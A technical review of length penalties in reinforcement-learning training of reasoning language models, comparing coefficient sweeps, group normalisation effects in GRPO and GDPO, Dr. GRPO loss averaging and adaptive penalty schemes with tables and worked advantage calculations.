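| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME 2024 accuracy (tokens) | MATH-500 accuracy (tokens) | Accuracy per 1,000 tokens, five benchmarks |
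|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% (1,510) | 43.6% (314) | 61.4 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% (2,781) | 70.4% (651) | 43.1 |
| 0.5 (default) | 28.8% (5,350) | 82.2% (1,417) | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% (7,557) | 84.8% (2,343) | 14.7 |
| Model before training | 27.9% (12,019) | 81.0% (4,636) | 7.2 |

When long correct answers earned a reward of 0, no more than wrong ones, accuracy collapsed. Accuracy also fell well below its starting level when they earned 0.3, even though every correct answer then scored above every wrong one. The two-method calculation explains this second drop. A long method that is right 90% of the time and earns 0.3 for each success has an average reward of 0.27, so a short method that earns the full reward does better once it is right more than 27% of the time.

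The last column divides accuracy by length, a common way to summarise efficiency. The model that scores best on this measure gets 92% of the AIME problems wrong. Cutting length from 5,000 tokens to 500 multiplies the score by ten if accuracy stays the same, so a model that makes this cut can lose almost 90% of its accuracy and still score higher than before.

Raising the reduced reward from its default to 0.7 added seven points on AIME 2024 and improved accuracy on most of the other benchmarks, but it made answers more than 50% longer, which Bian and colleagues call impractical under standard compute budgets. Someone with a larger budget could reasonably choose 0.7. Their sweep did not include a reward of 1, which would remove the penalty, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the default loses compared with the same training without a penalty.

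### Easy and hard problems respond differently

A coefficient that doesn't reduce accuracy on one benchmark can reduce it on another. *Think Dense, Not Long* tested a penalty that weakens on harder problems, using coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on a small model. Raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy on MATH-500 to 86.5%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 23.1% as the coefficient rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

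The second change is small enough to be noise. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the score averages 16 answers to each, so a score near 25% has a standard error of up to two points from sampling alone. The paper also reports 26.5% for its method in the main results, which is higher than any score in the sweep.

A stronger comparison in the same paper is between the full method and a version with a fixed penalty, which doesn't adjust for difficulty. With the fixed penalty, accuracy was 86.3% on MATH-500, almost the same as the full method's 86.2%, but 21.9% on AIME 2025, compared with the full method's 26.5%. A developer who tested only on MATH-500 would have preferred the fixed penalty, which also used fewer tokens there.

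In a more extreme case, Feng and colleagues removed both of their method's safeguards, and accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 96% on the easiest of its five difficulty levels to 7% on the hardest. In one of their examples, a uniform penalty cut the model's reasoning from 258 tokens to 28, and the model skipped necessary steps. A strong uniform penalty can therefore ruin performance on hard problems, though a weaker fixed coefficient might not have done so.

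A length penalty can hurt accuracy even on easy problems. *Think Dense, Not Long* also trained two models with GRPO and a linear length penalty. Compared with RLOO training without a penalty, the first model scored 9.0 points lower on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K but only 1.7 points lower on the harder AIME 2025. The second scored 10.0 points lower on GSM8K and 3.3 lower on AIME. Their GSM8K answers had shrunk to 421 and 224 tokens, respectively. The solvability limit alone does not predict the larger loss on GSM8K, because it allows larger coefficients for problems with short solutions. One possible cause is that GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Because the runs with and without the penalty used different algorithms, the penalty may not account for the whole loss.

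### When shorter answers become too short

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* has the most complete published tables of coefficients. A correct answer of L tokens earns 1 + α/√L, so a larger α gives a larger bonus for brevity. The researchers trained on GSM8K problems alone and averaged three training runs for each setting. These are some of the results for their seven-billion-parameter model, with answer lengths in brackets:

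| α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
| 1 | 91.6% (429) | 91.2% (2,015) | 55.0% (9,301) |
| 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,058) |
| 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
| 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |

Between α = 1 and α = 4, the loss in accuracy was small and inconsistent. At 8, the GSM8K result looked excellent, but accuracy on both harder benchmarks was about four points below its starting level. At 10, accuracy fell sharply on all three benchmarks. A sweep that doubled the coefficient from 1 to 8 would have ended just before this drop.

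The same values of α had different effects on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At α = 20, twice the setting that failed on the larger model, its AIME 2024 score was 28.3%, compared with 27.7% before training, but its MATH-500 score fell by five points. At α = 30, its AIME score dropped to 21.7%, while its GSM8K score was 79.8%, above the original 76.5%. A coefficient tuned on a small model is therefore unreliable for a larger one, which can be more sensitive to the penalty.

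The paper attributes collapse to a "capacity threshold", the length below which a model can no longer work out the answer. The penalty removes text the model doesn't need until answers reach that length, after which further shortening removes necessary steps and accuracy drops suddenly. The table is consistent with this. MATH-500 accuracy fell by 3 points as answers shrank from 1,906 tokens to 1,362, and by almost 10 more as they shrank to 816. But the researchers inferred the threshold from results like these rather than measuring it separately, and it presumably differs from problem to problem.

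The researchers also blame collapse on subtracted penalties that push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero, but this explanation is less convincing. Their main example is Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.4, which shortened answers abruptly and lowered accuracy. Under that reward, a correct answer always earns more than 0.6, well above zero. A trade-off like the one between the short and long methods explains the result better, since at α = 0.4 a short method could earn more reward than a long one while being up to 19 points less accurate.

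### How long to train before judging a coefficient

Some coefficients look fine until late in training. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) used GRPO with a fixed brevity bonus of 0.3 for correct answers and tested separate length penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 on wrong ones. Training eventually collapsed at every setting above zero. Without that penalty, the run with the first of two random seeds kept an accuracy of 84.4% and used 59% fewer tokens by step 1,200. Larger penalties generally shortened answers faster, but the runs did not collapse in order of penalty size, which the paper attributes to chance fluctuations early in training.

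Its working definition of collapse requires average reasoning length to fall below a threshold set for the task, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy to stay at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps. A 100-step run, like those of Arora and Zanette, is too short to meet this definition. Feng and colleagues saw training accuracy collapse after about 150 steps with a fixed sigmoid penalty, a collapse that a 100-step sweep would also have missed.

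Stopping early can also make a temporary drop in accuracy look like a collapse. In Bian and colleagues' training, accuracy dipped between about steps 100 and 150, when their length target was tightening fastest, and later recovered. The 200-step requirement prevents this mistake.

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the coefficient. In preliminary experiments for *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, answers became shorter and scores fell because the training code made many updates from each batch of rollouts. Making one update per batch solved the problem. In the main experiments, one penalised run failed after a numerical mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them. The same setting succeeded in a repeat run, so relying on the first run alone could have led to wrongly rejecting that coefficient.

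### Running a sweep

These experiments are a better guide to method than to particular values. Nearly all of the training sweeps concern mathematics, and none uses a model with more than seven billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found peaks in much larger models and on other tasks, but they compared the answers of fixed models and trained none with a penalty. Few papers repeat a setting with different seeds. Most also test a method that their own authors propose, so they have a reason to tune that method more carefully than its rivals. A developer should therefore treat published coefficients as starting points and run a sweep on their own model:

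1. Sample the starting model on a few hundred problems. Record how often it solves each one and how long its correct answers are. For a charge per token, 1 divided by the length of the longest necessary solution gives a ceiling. For a bounded penalty, use the model's real lengths and accuracies in the two-method calculation.
2. Divide the problems into easy and hard groups before training. Feng and colleagues put the line at a 75% success rate. Draw fresh samples to measure the starting accuracy of each group, because problems that the model failed by bad luck will otherwise seem to improve.
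3. Train with a coefficient of zero, using the same data, steps and length cap as the other runs. The model before training is a poor substitute, since reinforcement learning may have raised accuracy by more than the penalty took away. Repeat this run with at least one other seed to see how much results vary by chance.
4. Try several coefficients, including one that is probably too large. For Arora and Zanette's reward, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 cover the range that *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* tried. If accuracy drops between two of them, add a value in between.
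5. Continue each run for several hundred steps, or for as long as the final training will last. Plot accuracy and length for the two groups separately, together with the share of answers that reach the length cap.
6. Decide how much accuracy on hard problems the savings are worth, and choose the coefficient that saves the most tokens within that limit. The limit has to be larger than the difference between the zero-penalty runs, or the sweep cannot detect a breach. Apply a separate limit to easy problems.
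7. Train again at the chosen value with a new seed and test on problems that played no part in the choice. If the result is much worse, the coefficient is probably too close to a collapse, and a smaller one is safer.

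## How group normalisation changes a penalty's effect

Under GRPO, a smaller coefficient weakens the penalty on only some prompts. On prompts that the model always solves, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient, so a coefficient sweep does not change the penalty's strength there.

### Groups in which every answer is correct

Suppose a model solves a problem four times, in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Each correct answer earns 1, and the developer subtracts coefficient × length / 8,000. The table compares coefficients of 0.3 and 0.003:

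| Length of correct answer | Reward at 0.3 | Advantage | Reward at 0.003 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9625 | +1.34 | 0.999625 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.9250 | +0.45 | 0.999250 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.8875 | −0.45 | 0.998875 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.8500 | −1.34 | 0.998500 | −1.34 |

When every answer in a group is correct, a length-penalty coefficient of 0.003 takes only 0.0015 off the longest answer's reward, yet GRPO discourages that answer as strongly as it would with a coefficient of 0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 1 for correctness and leaves only the length term, then divides by the standard deviation. Making the coefficient a hundred times smaller shrinks the length term and the standard deviation equally, so the result is the same.

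Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the general formula. In an all-correct group with a penalty of β per token, an answer of L tokens has the advantage

A = −β(L − m) / (βs + ε)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the penalised lengths, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When βs is much larger than ε, β cancels. The coefficient regains its effect only when the penalty is so small that ε matters. If ε is 0.0001, the largest advantage in the example falls to 1.08 at a coefficient of 0.003, and to 0.05 at 0.00003.

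A penalty applied only to correct answers has the same problem here, because every answer in the group is correct. If the penalty also covers wrong answers, four wrong answers of these lengths get the same four advantages, and training favours the shortest one. *EFRame* (2025) warned about both cases, so it used binary rewards wherever possible.

### Groups with correct and wrong answers

Now suppose that the answers of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens are correct and those of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens are wrong. With a coefficient of 0.3 on all four, the correct answers get advantages of +1.07 (2,000 tokens) and +0.92 (4,000), and the wrong ones get −0.92 (1,000) and −1.07 (3,000). Correctness now decides the sign of every advantage because its standard deviation in this group is 0.5, while that of the length term is 0.042. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this as a general bias in GRPO, which favours the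 reward that varies most when developers add several together.

Lowering the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.003 weakens the penalty in the mixed group, as expected, and the gap in advantage between the two correct answers shrinks from 0.16 to 0.0015. The same change has no effect in the all-correct group. At 0.3, writing 1,000 fewer tokens raises the advantage by 0.08 in the mixed group and by 0.89 in the all-correct group, about eleven times as much. At 0.003, the increase is almost 1,200 times as large in the all-correct group. A developer who lowers the coefficient to protect accuracy therefore weakens the penalty on prompts that the model sometimes fails, but not on prompts that it always solves.

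Developers most want to save tokens on easy prompts, but brevity learned there can spread to other prompts because one network answers them all. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, training on school mathematics alone also shortened answers to competition problems.

The pressure towards brevity also grows during training, even with a fixed coefficient, because more groups become entirely correct as the model improves. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all 16 rollouts right in 19% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 85%. Part of the effect already appears in nearly unanimous groups. Li and colleagues point out that the advantages in a group sum to zero, so when 15 of 16 answers are correct, some of the longer correct ones may get negative advantages. If a correct-only penalty has a coefficient of 0.3 and the correct answers in such a group average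 2,000 tokens, training discourages any correct answer longer than about 3,500 tokens. If the sixteenth answer is also correct and of average length, the threshold drops to 2,000.

Real training includes both kinds of group, so the cancellation is only partial. Chang and colleagues' reward penalises only correct rollouts, and only for text after the reasoning first reaches the final answer. In their GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a coefficient of 0.0002 gave 4.0% higher accuracy than 0.0005, with a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. But the coefficient hardly mattered when Li and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's reward. The coefficient's effect presumably depends on the share of all-correct groups in the data.

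To keep the coefficient effective, Chang and colleagues switched to DAPO's dynamic sampling, which trains only on groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. This also removes the length pressure from prompts the model always solves and wastes the rollouts sampled for them. Their model's responses became as short after 50 steps of DAPO as after 600 steps of GRPO. They attribute most of the speedup to DAPO's separate penalty near the length limit, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of dropping the other groups.

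### Does penalising wrong answers cause collapse?

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* blames group normalisation for the collapses in its sweep of length penalties on wrong answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps in groups of 16, and every run in the sweep also gave correct answers a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. Later results were as follows, with average tokens in brackets:

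| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.0% (2,977) | 84.4% (2,255) |
| 0, second run | 87.8% (2,778) | 67.8% (970) | 59.6% (591) |
| 0.01 | 87.8% (2,879) | 65.4% (1,005) | 65.8% (901) |
| 0.05 | 88.0% (3,366) | 62.8% (832) | 61.8% (991) |
| 0.10 | 86.8% (3,874) | 82.8% (1,812) | 66.2% (1,453) |

Accuracy ended between 62% and 66% at every non-zero weight. One of the two correct-only runs did even worse.

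The paper gives two causes for the collapses at non-zero weights. In mixed groups, the penalty gives longer wrong answers slightly lower advantages, and this bias accumulates over many steps. In groups where every answer is wrong, only length varies. The paper argues that advantages in these groups grow without limit as the answers approach the same length, and that the resulting updates pull the model towards writing nothing. It attributes the correct-only collapse to the same process among correct answers.

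The reward printed in the paper does not fit this account. Its term for wrong answers is −weight × (1 − L / Lmax), where Lmax is 8,192 tokens. At a weight of 0.1, a wrong answer of 500 tokens loses 0.094 and one of 8,000 tokens loses 0.002, so the reward favours longer wrong answers. The analysis assumes a term of −βL, which favours shorter ones. The proposed mechanism could have caused these collapses only if the printed formula is a misprint and the training code used a different one.

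The other runs do not settle the question. One subtracted 0.3 × L / Lmax from every reward and fell to 68.0%. This favoured shorter wrong answers, but it also penalised correct ones. Another run used a published method called GRPO-LEAD and fell to 55.8%. The paper appears to count GRPO-LEAD among the methods that put a length signal on wrong answers, all of which collapsed, but the printed version of the method's reward gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

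No advantage in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of 16, so the paper is also mistaken in claiming that advantages grow without limit. Its proof covers groups of two. With two different rewards, each lies half their difference from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half their difference, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. Only the sensitivity to length grows without bound. Wrong answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens get +1 and −1, and so do wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens. All-wrong groups can therefore turn trivial differences in length into full-sized updates, but not the explosive ones the paper describes.

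A simpler explanation is that the brevity bonus caused all four collapses in the table. Every run used it, and its coefficient cancels whenever all 16 answers are correct. For a model this accurate, all-correct groups are probably much more common than all-wrong ones. Five runs are too few to rule this explanation out. Even if the term on wrong answers made no difference, a single survivor would have a 40% chance of being one of the two correct-only runs. Leaving wrong answers unpenalised is still sensible, because it removes the reward for keeping them short. But this experiment does not show that penalising them causes collapse, or that not doing so prevents it.

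The paper's remedy is ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), which combines three measures:

- Only correct answers earn a brevity bonus.
- The bonus compares an answer's length with a budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers and never below 512 tokens.
- The bonus starts with a coefficient of 0.02. The algorithm multiplies it by 1.02 while accuracy holds, and by 0.95 if accuracy has dropped by at least two percentage points over 100 steps. The coefficient stays between 0.01 and 0.5.

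After 1,200 steps, the ACOER model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. GRPO with no length term reached 88.8% with 4,091 tokens, so the length term accounts for only part of that saving. ACOER's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, but rose from 30.0% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, a gain of two problems out of 30. The researchers say the small accuracy gains over stable alternatives are not statistically significant.

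ACOER avoided collapse in the reported run, but its design does not guarantee this. Lowering the coefficient has almost no effect in all-correct groups, where normalisation cancels it, so the safeguard works mainly through mixed groups. Anyone copying the method also needs to repair its formula. The bonus is proportional to log(1 + 5(1 − L / budget)), which is undefined once an answer exceeds the budget by 20%. Because the budget is 85% of the average length, the bonus is undefined for any correct answer more than 2% longer than average, unless the 512-token minimum applies. The code must limit the value somehow.

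### Binary length penalties

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* also argues that binary penalties, which depend only on whether an answer exceeds a limit, are stable whether or not they apply to wrong answers, because the reward's slope is zero at almost every length. But GRPO doesn't use that slope. It compares the rewards of sampled answers, which differ whenever some answers are over the limit and others are not. In a group of 16 correct answers with one over the limit, that answer gets a normalised advantage of −3.87, however small the penalty.

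In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a binary length reward failed under GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics for 500 steps. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not it was correct. Within about 100 steps it reached almost the full length reward, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered but began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply.

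This failure looks different from the collapses in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, where answers became very short, and the two studies used different models and settings. It still shows that a binary penalty is not enough to make GRPO stable. A better argument for binary penalties than the one about slope is that once every answer is within the limit, shortening answers further earns no extra reward.

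### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to the information that GRPO loses when it normalises the sum of several rewards. Suppose there are two rollouts and two binary rewards, and one rollout earns neither reward. The advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other rollout earns one reward or both, even though the difference in quality is larger when it earns both.

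Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

where A₁ and A₂ are the advantages that GRPO would compute from each reward alone, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. In the example, a rollout that wins on both rewards now gets +2 before this last step, and one that wins on a single reward gets +1.

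Under GDPO, the weight on a length penalty still works as intended in all-correct groups. Halving it halves the length part of the advantage there too, relative to the correctness part elsewhere in the batch. The drawback is that GDPO cancels the coefficient inside the penalty in every group, including mixed ones. Only the weight outside the penalty still matters, and its natural default of 1 makes the penalty very strong.

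In the earlier mixed group with both weights at 1, the 4,000-token correct answer gets +1 for correctness and −1.34 for length, a total of −0.34 before batch normalisation. The 1,000-token wrong answer gets −1 and +1.34, a total of +0.34. Training would therefore discourage the correct answer and reinforce the wrong one. To prevent that in this group, the length weight must be below 0.75, and a weight of about 0.08 would match GRPO with a coefficient of 0.3. A developer who switches from GRPO to GDPO therefore has to choose the length weight again.

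GDPO was more stable than GRPO in NVIDIA's experiments. With GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correctness kept improving to the end of training. The model scored 29.8% on AIME 2024 before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. On the other mathematics benchmarks, GDPO did better than GRPO with the smallest model, but results were mixed with two larger models. *Two is better than one* (2026) tested separate normalisation on another 1.5-billion-parameter model with two different rewards. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then gradually fell when they were simply added together.

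Cancellation in all-correct groups probably does not explain GRPO's decline in the NVIDIA experiments, because both methods used dynamic sampling, which normally drops those groups.

### Paying the length reward only for correct answers

Lowering the weight of the length reward had little effect at first. On a seven-billion-parameter model, halving it from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over 4,000 tokens by 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. A model can keep almost every answer under the limit, and even a reduced weight can be enough to make it do so.

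Changing the condition for the reward worked better. In a second set of runs, an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The seven-billion-parameter model gave these results on AIME 2024:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, any answer can earn the length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, any answer can earn it | 53.1% | 0.2% |
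| GRPO, only correct answers can earn it | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, only correct answers can earn it | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The mixed group shows why the condition matters. Suppose the limit is 3,500 tokens, so that only the longer correct answer exceeds it. With equal weights, and before GDPO's batch normalisation, the advantages are:

| Rollout | GRPO, any answer | GDPO, any answer | GRPO, correct only | GDPO, correct only |
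|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1.73 | +1.58 | +1.51 | +2.73 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.73 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.90 | −1.58 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.90 | −1.58 |

When any answer can earn the length reward, GRPO scores the long correct answer no higher than a wrong one. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, does slightly worse and scores it below both wrong answers. Giving the length reward only to correct answers fixes this under either algorithm.

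The gain from 53.1% to 57.7% is encouraging but uncertain, because sampling alone gives each AIME score a standard error of up to about two points. Accuracy also rose by one to two points on two other benchmarks, stayed the same on MATH, and fell slightly on the fifth. The share of over-long AIME answers grew from 0.2% to 12.3%, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. The condition did make the weight useful again. With the condition, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers, so a developer can choose the tradeoff.

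### Dividing the loss by answer length

The standard form of GRPO also has a length bias even when the reward doesn't depend on length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace this bias to how GRPO averages its training loss, first over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts. Each token in a rollout of L tokens therefore has weight A / L, where A is the rollout's advantage.

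Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1. Each token carries −0.002 in a 500-token answer and −0.0002 in a 5,000-token answer. Tokens in the longer answer are discouraged a tenth as much, so training shifts wrong answers towards greater length. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more reinforcement. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument. It also found that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it learned from both correct and wrong answers than from correct ones alone.

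The correction, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides every rollout's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum answer length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answers grew at first under both algorithms. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO kept length under control. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the length division.

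Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers may partly reflect this bias instead of better reasoning. They also found the problem outside GRPO. In March 2025 they checked five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization and found that all five divided by response length, although the algorithm's mathematical definition does not.

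A developer whose model writes increasingly long answers should check how the code averages the loss before adding a length penalty. If the growth comes mainly from wrong answers, a penalty on correct answers only does not address it directly, and a penalty on every answer encourages the model to fail quickly. Changing how the loss is averaged removes the length bias without adding another reward term. *What Broke &amp; Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when length gradually increases but accuracy does not.

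### Removing the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty coefficient affects the size of the advantages again. In the first example, the all-correct group's advantages then range from −0.056 to +0.056 at a coefficient of 0.3, and from −0.00056 to +0.00056 at 0.003. Without the division, a thousand extra tokens lower an answer's advantage by the same amount in every group, whether or not the other answers are correct.

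Dividing by the standard deviation has a much smaller effect when the reward is only 0 or 1. In a group of 16 with mixed rewards, the standard deviation lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division magnifies one prompt's advantages by at most about twice as much as another's. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts with 0-or-1 rewards. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. With a length term, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the same division can make a tiny penalty dominate.

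However, some reward terms need that amplification. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Averaged over five runs of each algorithm, 76.3% of answers had the correct format after GRPO and 80.7% after GDPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the figure was 0%, lower than the 4.7% before training. The correctness reward still reached about the same level as with GDPO, so the model had learned the task but not the format.

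They describe this as instability and do not isolate the cause. A likely reason is that the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward, so it dominates the raw differences between rollouts. With the division, a group whose answers differ only in format still produces a full-sized update. The same division that makes a length penalty too strong on easy prompts may therefore be necessary for a model to learn a weak format reward.

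If the reward consists of correctness and a length term that applies only to correct answers, removing the division is the simplest choice, and Arora and Zanette's experience supports it. If the reward also includes a format term, the developer can give that term a larger weight or teach the format beforehand by supervised fine-tuning. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as the later recipe DLER does.

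Before choosing a penalty coefficient, a developer can sample the starting model and compute the advantages, as well as the rewards, for an all-correct group, a mixed group and an all-wrong group. Repeating this with a coefficient ten times smaller shows whether the coefficient has any effect, and takes far less compute than a sweep.

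## Adapting the penalty or doing without one

A fixed penalty coefficient that shortens answers to easy problems can remove the incentive to attempt hard ones, and its effect changes as the model improves. Some researchers therefore tie the penalty to difficulty, accuracy, past answers or a target length. Others argue that the training algorithm matters more than the penalty, or that answers can become shorter without a penalty.

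### Scaling the penalty by difficulty

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, propose the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which charges more per token on prompts that the model usually solves. For a group of n rollouts, the reward is

R = c − βL × max(p, 1/n)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length in tokens, β is the coefficient and p is the share of correct rollouts in the group. GRPO already samples several rollouts per prompt, so measuring p costs nothing extra. Anyone copying the formula should note that the paper also calls the length factor a normalisation constant. If it were constant, every rollout in a group would lose the same amount and the penalty would have no effect.

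Xiang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and tested it with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% | 80% | 2,326 | 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 51% | 3,309 | 2,107 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22% | 24% | 3,906 | 2,254 |

The model used 72% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 42% fewer on AIME. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times before training, because training shortened its answers to hard problems by less than its answers to easy ones. The token limit favours the trained model. The original averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so the limit must have cut off most of its answers, and the table doesn't compare ALP with a model that has room to finish.

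The solve rate may not be what makes the method adapt. It multiplies every penalty in a group by the same number, and standard GRPO largely cancels such a number when the answers are all correct or all wrong. The coefficient in the main experiment was only 0.0000001. Suppose that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens and that GRPO's constant ε is 0.000001:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Penalty on 4,000 tokens | Advantage gained by writing 1,000 fewer tokens |
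|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0004 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.000025 | 0.86 |

On this calculation, the penalty is strong on prompts the model always solves and negligible on those it sometimes solves, mostly because of normalisation. It is also strong on prompts the model never solves, which ALP was supposed to protect. Raising ε to 0.0001 lowers the last figure to 0.06. Arora and Zanette's penalty, which has no difficulty term, also produced a model that used 4.57 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, although training started from a different model. A developer who wants the solve rate to control the penalty should stop dividing by the group's standard deviation.

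### Waiting until accuracy is high enough

Moonshot delayed the length penalty for Kimi k1.5 to avoid slowing early learning. In *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead applied Moonshot's penalty from the first step, at weights from 0.01 to 1, while training a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. The model's answers quickly became very short.

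Their alternative, which they call a lazy length penalty in the published version, *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), lowers an answer's reward only when three conditions hold:

- The answer is correct.
- It is longer than the shortest correct answer in its group by more than a set tolerance, which was 200 tokens for the puzzles and 50 to 100 for mathematics.
- Accuracy on the current batch is within a set margin of the best batch so far. The margin was five percentage points in most experiments.

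While accuracy is high enough, a correct answer within the tolerance gets a bonus of 0.5. A longer correct answer gets between 0.5 and −0.5, depending on where its length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct answers. If the correct answers have 1,000, 1,150, 1,600 and 2,000 tokens, the bonuses are 0.5, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.5. If accuracy has fallen too far, every bonus is zero.

According to the published abstract, the penalty starts only once accuracy is steadily improving, but the formula doesn't require this. The first batch is automatically the best so far, so the penalty can apply from the first step. The accuracy test is also noisy. Each batch in the puzzle experiment had 64 answers, which gives a standard error of about six points at 50% accuracy even if the answers are independent. One lucky batch could therefore raise the record and switch off the penalty for many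 later batches.

Even so, the method worked well in the reported tests. On the puzzles, average accuracy was 93%, compared with 79% for training without a length term, and the final model's answers averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. On mathematics, answers were 11% to 33% shorter over the course of training, and accuracy ranged from 0.1 points lower to 1.7 points higher than without a length term. Shorter answers also reduce the compute needed for training, because the model generates fewer tokens in each step.

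Removing the accuracy condition shortened the puzzle answers further but reduced accuracy. Results changed little with tolerances between 100 and 300 tokens, but worsened with a tolerance of zero. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to tune both thresholds by hand.

A gentler option is to vary the coefficient gradually instead of switching it on and off. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Su and Cardie that continuously adjusts the coefficient according to the model's accuracy. ACOER similarly raises and lowers its brevity bonus slowly.

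### Comparing answers with the model's own record

Most group-based penalties compare an answer only with others from the same training step. If all of them are long, the least long still earns a bonus. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, instead record the shortest correct answer that the model has given to each problem so far. With this record written as h, they first compute

f = cos(min(πL / 2h, π))

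which is positive for answers shorter than h, zero at h and negative for longer ones. A correct answer earns 1 + max(f, −0.7), and a wrong one earns min(f, 0). Until the model has solved a problem once, there is no length term.

If the record is 500 tokens, a correct answer earns 1.87 at 167 tokens, 1 at 500 and 0.30 at 750. A wrong answer earns 0 at 400 tokens and −0.71 at 750. The 167-token answer would also become the new record. Every correct answer scores above every wrong one. Short wrong answers are not penalized, which Huang and colleagues hope will encourage the model to try shorter solutions.

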